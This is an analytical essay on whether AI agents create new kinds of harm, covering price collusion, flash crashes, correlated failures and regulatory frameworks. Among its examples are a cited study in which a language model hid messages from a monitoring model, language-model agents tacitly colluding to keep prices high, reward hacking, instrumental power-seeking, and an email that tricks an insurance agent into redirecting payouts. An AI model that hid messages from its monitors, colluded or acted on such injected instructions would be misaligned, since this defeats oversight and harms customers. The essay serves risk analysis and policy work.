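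In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulated markets that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple method for learning from experience how much each choice will earn in the long run. If one algorithm cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

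Pricing algorithms may already have colluded outside the laboratory. Many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms from 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. These algorithms weren't language models, so algorithmic collusion isn't a new harm if the comparison includes earlier AI.

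Language models make algorithmic collusion easier. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out that Q-learning needs long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit it. They put two language-model agents in charge of competing firms and told each to maximise its firm's long-term profit. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales. The agents couldn't message each other, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. They quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report the same result for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

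The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A manager could therefore raise prices with an innocent-looking sentence in the prompt, and might not realize it.

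Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where high prices are harder to sustain because both firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. They first ran seven older learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, including each against itself, with ten runs per pairing and ten million rounds per run. Prices ended up competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, and in five of the seven with it. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the cost of the goods and 1 is the highest price allowed.

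Whether the language-model agents kept prices high depended on how Bichler and colleagues set them up. Agents that saw the full record of both firms' prices and named a new price every round could keep them high, even in this market. Other agents received summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds. When these agents played against each other, their prices fell towards the competitive level.

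This is decent evidence that language-model agents can collude where most older algorithms compete, although two copies of UCB also colluded. Speed is probably the more important difference. The older algorithms took between 100,000 and ten million rounds to settle when they could learn only from their own results. If a shop changes its prices once an hour, 100,000 rounds take more than 11 years. A language model needs no such training, so a shop could start using one right away.

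Pricing agents' ability to keep prices high without an agreement seems less new when compared with what people already do. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can keep prices high just by watching each other's signs, which economists call tacit collusion. Competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms, so it has always had trouble with high prices that nobody agreed on. If agents make tacit collusion common, this old gap in the law will matter much more. Tacit collusion by agents is therefore an amplified risk, although regulators may need new remedies for it.

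Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, not just price-fixing, so the term probably covers the attack on Hugging Face. They also cite an experiment in which one language model hid a message in ordinary text for another to decode, while an equally capable model watched for secrets. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Spies and prisoners have long hidden messages in innocent letters, but it is unusual that a company's own software might do so.

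### Chain reactions and identical agents

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues use this "flash crash" as their example of a feedback loop, in which each program's trades move the prices that other programs react to. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Researchers later concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

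Simple software could already create runaway feedback loops, so this kind of harm isn't new with AI agents. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million by reacting to each other. Suppose one seller always charges 25% more than its rival, perhaps because it has better reviews, and the rival always charges 1% less than that seller. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they raise the price by about 24% every round, and a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds.

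Errors can also spread through a group without a loop. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that answer questions together. They measured how each agent responds to errors in its input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through the group. In tests with three models and six ways of organising the agents, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The study doesn't measure harm, but it suggests that developers can foresee much of a group's behaviour by testing its members, as long as the tests include faulty messages from other agents.

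A more distinctive feature of today's agents is that many of them run on the same few models. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers and enough cash for 100 of them to withdraw their savings on any one day. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of withdrawing on a given day, about ten do so, and the chance that even 30 do is less than one in a million. But suppose all 1,000 rely on the same model, and on one day in 100 it withdraws everyone's savings. The average is still ten withdrawals a day, but the bank runs out of money about once every 100 days. Multiplying the number of actions by the average loss, as in the earlier formula for expected harm, would not capture this risk.

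People can also act together, as in bank runs, which happened long before computers, usually because a rumour made everyone afraid at once. Governments now insure deposits, which removes the reason for fear, but this might not work on agents. Hammond and colleagues mention "hyper-switching", in which assistants keep moving their users' money to whoever offers the best deal. An agent seeking a higher interest rate isn't reacting to fear of losing the deposit, so insurance won't stop it from moving the money. This would be a new risk by the remedy test, except that banks could require notice before large withdrawals, as some savings accounts already do, and that works whatever the reason for withdrawing.

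Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, no matter who is selling. This works because the exchange can stop everyone at once. Agents that deal with one another across the open internet may have no institution that can do this, and building one would be harder than adding a rule to an exchange.

### Handing over many small decisions

Chan and colleagues are more concerned with what happens when a society delegates a great deal to agents. They expect systemic and delayed harms, collective disempowerment, and harms that nobody has identified yet. They also accept that many harms of automated decision-making carry over to agents, which raises the question of what agents add in each case.

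A systemic harm is one that pervades a society, and a delayed harm appears some time after its cause. The individual decisions behind such harms can be trivial. If software raises rents by $10 a month, a tenant may hardly notice, but tenants in 100,000 flats together pay $12 million more a year. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. This case illustrates systemic harm well, but it doesn't show a new kind of harm because the algorithm is an older technology. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier research on the long-term effects of algorithms on hiring, privacy and the environment.

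Chan and colleagues' better example is a recommendation system that learns to keep people watching over months or years. A simple system predicts what users will like next. One that plans ahead can also do well by changing what they like, for instance by making their tastes easier to satisfy. This is a different mechanism, and it comes from long-term planning, one of the paper's four characteristics of agency. Chan and colleagues report that YouTube and Facebook were already using systems of this kind by 2023, though they say nobody had worked out how to measure the problem in practice. Advertisers have long tried to change people's tastes, but they couldn't adjust the advertisement to each person every few minutes.

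Collective disempowerment means that a community loses its ability to decide together how to govern itself. Chan and colleagues think this could happen in two ways. Everyone could gradually lose power as one organisation after another delegates a little more, each too little to cause concern. Or power could pass to the people who build and own the systems. They describe this second possibility as a worsening of an existing harm, writing that agents could "exacerbate an already extreme concentration of power".

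The loss of power by everyone is a stronger candidate for a new kind of harm. Research on automated decisions has mostly looked at individuals, such as a defendant who can't challenge the score that keeps him in jail, though a court can at least examine that score. If an agent ran a country's economic policy, each decision would depend on earlier ones and on what the agent planned to do next. Chan and colleagues argue that explaining one of these decisions wouldn't explain the plan. They cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, who holds that political power is legitimate only if people can find out why those who have it make the decisions they do.

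But people already live under decisions they don't understand. Few voters could explain why a central bank raised interest rates, but they are protected because a parliament can question the bankers, replace them or change the law. Parliament could do the same with an agent only if enough people still knew how to do the work, so what Microsoft calls "organizational knowledge loss" would matter far more in a government than in an accounts department. A society that couldn't take its decisions back would be in an unusual position, though perhaps not an unprecedented one, since the subjects of an absolute monarch couldn't do so either.

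Chan and colleagues describe behaviours that could cause harms not yet identified. One is reward hacking, which later played a part in the attack on Hugging Face. Another is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving other goals. Money helps with almost anything, for example, so an agent with a harmless task might try to get money or influence that nobody meant it to have. They cite a 2022 experiment in which more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for the results its developers want) made a language model say more often that it wanted such things. They warn against reading too much into this, because a model that expresses a goal may not pursue it.

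Nobody can compare an unidentified harm with the harms of automated decision-making. The category of unidentified harms is a prediction that new harms will appear, so it isn't evidence that they have.

### Categories without cases

*How are AI agents used?* called the structural risks of agents mostly theoretical in March 2026 and gave only hypothetical examples. Agents might flood emergency telephone lines designed for people, or cause a bank run by withdrawing money at the same time. Hammond and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that most of the risks in their report "have not yet emerged".

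Some later evidence makes this look slightly out of date. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a large group of agents can harm an outsider, so there is now an example of harm from a group. But it involved one company's agents in one test, not a society delegating too much. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study which found that profit margins grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Weaker competition could explain that result, but so could algorithms cutting waste or more successful firms adopting them first. The study also covers AI pricing in general, not just language-model agents. None of this shows that language-model agents have colluded in a real market.

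A kind of harm can be distinct in principle even if it has never happened. Someone in 1900 could have correctly described a collision between two airliners as a distinct kind of accident, because it takes two aircraft, even though there were no airlines yet. In the same way, a bank run that starts because many agents share a model differs from one that starts with a rumour, whether or not it ever happens.

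So people who disagree about novelty may be making different claims. The claim that agents *could* cause new kinds of harm requires only a plausible mechanism that the baseline lacks, while the claim that they *do* requires cases. A sceptic who points to the lack of cases has a good answer to the second claim but a weak one to the first. The enabler test can be applied to a hypothetical case, but the observation test requires a real one.

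The lack of cases becomes more informative as people use more agents. Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare when Hammond and colleagues wrote, so the lack of cases meant little then. Suppose agents ran 300 markets for a year without a crash. If the markets were independent, we could be fairly confident that the yearly chance of a crash in any one of them was below about 1%. But if the agents all ran on the same model, the result might be little more informative than a year without a crash in a single market.

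Some categories may also look empty because their cases are hard to recognise. A stock market crash makes the news within minutes, but if two shops' agents keep prices 5% too high, investigators have no secret meeting or agreement to find, and customers may never know they overpaid.

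## Does the answer change what developers and regulators should do?

Companies and regulators have to decide how to handle agents before anyone settles whether the harms are new. They can either create a separate category for agent risks, with its own tests and rules, or put those risks under existing categories. Lawyers faced a similar choice over the internet in the 1990s.

### The law of the horse

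In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, the American judge Frank Easterbrook (1996) compared internet law to a course on the law of horses. Courts had heard many cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses, but Easterbrook thought a course that collected them would "miss unifying principles". A student who read every case about kicks, for example, would learn little about the law of injuries. He wanted lawyers to work out sound rules for intellectual property in general and then apply them to computer networks.

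Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers could write good rules for a technology they barely understood. He expected his own knowledge of it to be out of date within five years. He granted that computers made copying cheaper and breaking the law more tempting, which might justify more money for prosecutors. But he saw this as "movement along a cost continuum", and no reason to change the law itself. People who think agents only amplify known harms could likewise argue that an increase in those harms calls for more of the existing remedies.

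In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig replied that some rules depend on features of their setting that people take for granted. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. Online sellers couldn't see their customers, so the same ban failed there. Similarly, a customer would notice a shop's staff following her around and writing down everything she looked at, and she could leave. A website could record the same things without her knowing, so she had no chance to object.

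Lessig thought the internet was worth studying because it showed something about law in general, not because every subject needs its own law. In the introduction to the published version of *The Law of the Horse*, he writes, "I am not defending the law of the horse." Laws constrain people, but so do social norms, prices and what he calls architecture, which is how the physical world or a piece of software is built. A wall stops people from snooping whether or not there is a law against it. When the architecture changes, lawmakers can change the law or try to change the architecture back.

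The two disagree less than one might expect, because Easterbrook was willing to fill a gap in the law once he had found one. He wanted to create property rights where none existed, for example in internet addresses, because anyone could register a presidential campaign's name and post a satire there.

Lessig and Easterbrook differ more over known harms that get worse. Lessig points out that someone could buy a list of ten million email addresses for $100. If sending the emails costs nothing and each sale earns $20, the sender breaks even after five sales. Unwanted advertising wasn't new, but Lessig still thought the law should make it expensive again, perhaps by requiring senders to label it. Easterbrook would probably prefer to enforce existing law more strictly, judging by his argument about copying. Lessig seems right about email, because no realistic number of prosecutors could keep up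 with advertising that cheap. If so, agents could also need new rules even if they only make known harms worse.

### The same arguments about agents

Easterbrook's argument counts against putting all agent risks in one category. An insurer with an "agentic AI" category would list leaked letters, mistaken payments and unfair loan decisions together, though they have little in common except that an agent was involved. The insurer's privacy officer knows more about preventing leaks than someone who has studied only the leaks that agents cause.

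Lessig's argument is a reason to look for general rules that depend on something agents lack. Many companies require a second employee to approve any large payment. The rule works because the second employee might notice what the first one missed, and because she could lose her job over a careless signature. If a company replaces both employees with copies of the same model, every payment still gets two approvals, as the rule requires, but the second copy will often make the same mistake as the first.

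The insurer could write a special rule for agents, or it could change the general rule to require two independent approvals. The second option is probably better, because it also covers two clerks who each sign whatever the other has signed. The insurer would then be fixing a general rule because agents revealed a gap in it, which is close to what Lessig thought the internet could teach lawyers.

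### What a separate category can add

One argument for separate categories is that people tend to check for the risks on their list. Eticas found that most of the general frameworks it compared had no close match for agent risks, so an auditor using one of those might not ask about agents at all.

Agents also need tests of whole sequences of actions. Guidehouse's *Beyond GenAI governance*, an article by a consultancy that advises companies on AI governance, warns of systems that take "approved actions across multiple systems in unsafe sequences". For example, an insurer might allow its agent to change a customer's bank details and to pay out small claims. Testing either action alone would find nothing wrong, but a thief could email the agent and get it to replace a customer's bank details with the thief's own, then pay out a claim.

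Testing sequences of actions also takes much more work than testing single actions. An agent with 20 tools has 20 possible single actions but 20^3, or 8,000, possible sequences of three. Nobody will test them all, so testers have to pick the dangerous ones, and a checklist about a model's answers doesn't help them choose. Singapore's IMDA tells companies to test whether an agent carries out the whole task accurately, follows the company's policies and uses its tools properly, and says this will need new ways of testing.

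A separate entry can also make someone responsible for the risk. The insurer's agent may run on one company's model and another's platform, with permissions from the IT department and instructions from the claims department. If it changes the wrong customer's bank details, each of the four can blame another. IMDA warns that involving many parties diffuses accountability, and that autonomy makes it harder to assign responsibilities designed for fixed procedures. Naming one person responsible for the risk would help, although the insurer could also do that under an existing heading.

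### What it can cost

Putting harms caused by agents in a separate category can hide the size of a problem. Suppose the insurer investigates its data protection whenever it has ten leaks in a year. Clerks cause seven leaks and agents cause five. If the privacy officer records only the clerks' leaks and the AI team records only the agents', neither count reaches ten, and the insurer doesn't investigate even though it had 12 leaks.

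Focusing on new kinds of harm can also lead developers to neglect familiar harms to users. A team with a limited budget may spend its time on rigged votes among agents and never check whether its agent rejects more claims from one group of customers than from another. The developers in the interview study already talked more about threats to their products than about wider effects. Microsoft's experience suggests that neglecting familiar problems would be a mistake, since most of the weaknesses its red team highlighted in 2026 were ones that its first list had classed as existing.

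Another danger is that people will act as if existing law didn't apply. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026) presents Singapore's framework as a response to "unique risks that require new approaches", although the framework calls the risks familiar. The firm doesn't claim that older laws have stopped applying, but a client who reads only that its risks are unique might wait for a law on agents before checking whether its agent complies with existing data protection law.

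These drawbacks come from how people use a category, and a careful company could avoid most of them. The insurer could keep one record of all its leaks, whatever the cause, and note which ones involved an agent. It would then have separate controls for agents without counting the harm separately.

### Extending a framework or starting again

Singapore issued separate guidelines for AI agents in January 2026 but did not write new principles for them. The government called the guidelines "first-of-its-kind", but MDDI, the digital ministry, said at the launch that they build on the country's general AI framework from 2020. IMDA writes that the principles of transparency, accountability and fairness still apply and that companies need to translate them into practice for agents.

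The translation can still be specific. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published a revised version in May 2026. It recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to it. A reviewer who approves 600 requests in an hour spends an average of six seconds on each, which suggests that the review may be a formality. A company could have a general rule requiring human approval for important actions and never think to measure how reviewers respond. The revision also added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks, so Singapore does add categories when it thinks the existing ones are incomplete.

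The University of California, Berkeley published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, calls the profile a "significant departure from existing frameworks" and reports its claim that traditional model-centred approaches can't adequately deal with the risks of agents. Other descriptions suggest more continuity with existing work. *Measuring agentic AI risk*, a blog post by the software vendor Speeki, describes the profile as a supplement to the section on measurement in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, Bay Area Science's announcement of the launch event, says that agents present "many of the same risks" as other advanced AI, but that their independence brings new challenges.

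The Berkeley profile looks more like an extension than a replacement. But according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, Berkeley researchers had already written a profile for general-purpose AI, and five of the six people who wrote the agent profile worked on an update of that earlier profile. A company whose agent runs on a general-purpose model could therefore end up with NIST's framework and two profiles, and would have to work out for itself where they overlap.

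The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence by experts from many countries, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate category for agents. According to Inside Privacy, malfunctions in the report are cases where AI systems fail or "operate outside intended parameters", which includes an insurer's agent that breaks into a hospital's records without anyone telling it to. A run on a bank by agents that share a model would be a systemic risk. The report still treats agents as a reason for more concern within these categories, because they compound the unreliability of current AI.

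Broad headings do little harm in a report like this, which summarises evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. Nobody has to design a test or assign a duty based on the word "malfunction". A company that copied the three headings into its own list of risks would still have to design the tests and assign the duties.

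### How the EU applies its general rules

The European Union has taken a position close to Easterbrook's. Agents are "not a separate category of AI" under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, because the act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model already cover them. Which duties apply depends mostly on what the agent does and what model it runs on:

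| Duty | When it applies to an agent | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Whenever the agent is an AI system | Already applies |
| Transparency | If the agent is meant to deal with people or generate content | 2 August 2026 |
| Extra safety requirements | If the agent counts as a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Management of systemic risk | If the agent's underlying model poses a systemic risk | Already applies |

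The general rules take agency into account. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive when the EU designates it as posing a systemic risk. Developers of such models then have to consider how people might use them in agents. The EU can therefore set stricter requirements for agents without defining the term, which is useful because, as the Commission admits, people use it inconsistently.

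The EU AI Act's weak point may be its reliance on intended use. Suppose a company has an agent write weekly summaries of a team's projects, and the agent decides to add a score for each employee's work. The act treats systems intended for evaluating employees as high-risk, but nobody intended this one to evaluate anyone. The act assumes that the people who supply a system decide what it is for, and an agent that chooses its own steps weakens that assumption. The EU could fill this gap without a separate law on agents by adding a duty to stop them from drifting into high-risk uses.

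The EU may change its approach. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and is paying for outside help to evaluate agents' safety and security. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave the same account of the law in April 2026, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks from agents.

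### A rule for deciding

One sensible rule is to create a separate category for agent harms only if it would lead people to adopt a control, measurement or duty that they would not have considered under the general category. This differs slightly from testing whether existing remedies fail, because people can overlook a remedy that works. For example, an insurer using a checklist designed for a model's answers might not think to check which folders its agent can open.

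IMDA gives two examples that make good test cases. In one, an agent that buys supplies for a company is biased in its choice of vendors. Suppose small firms submit 200 of the 500 bids and win 20 of the 100 contracts. Their success rate is 10%, compared with about 27% for large firms. The difference doesn't prove bias, since the small firms' bids may have been worse, but it is a reason for the company to investigate. A company with a general category for unfair treatment would make this comparison whether a person, a scoring program or an agent had picked the winners, so it doesn't need a separate category for agents.

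The agent might also search for vendors itself, in which case small firms it never contacted wouldn't appear among the bids. The company would have to check which firms the agent found as well as which it chose. An auditor of scoring programs might not think of this, but an auditor of human buyers would, because buyers have always been able to favour their friends by inviting only them to bid. One extra line in the entry on unfair treatment would probably cover this.

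In IMDA's other example, one agent makes up a stock figure and other agents act on it. Suppose a warehouse holds 900 units and needs 1,000, so it should order 100. The first agent reports a stock of 90, the second orders 910 units, and the third books ten lorries instead of one. The second and third agents do their sums correctly. A general entry for inaccurate AI would prompt the company to measure how often each agent is wrong. An error rate of one in 1,000 might look fine, but it doesn't show how much damage a single wrong figure can do once other agents rely on it.

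By this rule, a separate category is justified here because it prompts extra measures. The company could give a false figure to the agents that work with the first one and see how far the figure spreads. It could also hold any order more than twice the usual size until someone has checked it, and make one person responsible for the whole chain of agents rather than one for each.

However, a company that had always worried about typing errors in its orders might already limit their size. Its general category was supply-chain mistakes rather than "inaccurate AI", and that category would have prompted much of the protection that the agents need. The rule's answer therefore depends on the company, which is reasonable for a rule about what to do but would be a serious fault in a definition of novelty.

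The rule also favours narrow categories over broad ones. "Errors that spread from one agent to another" passes in the warehouse, but that doesn't justify moving biased purchasing under an "agentic AI" heading. A category may also stop being useful. Once the company routinely tests all its software for errors that spread, with or without agents, it can delete the separate entry.
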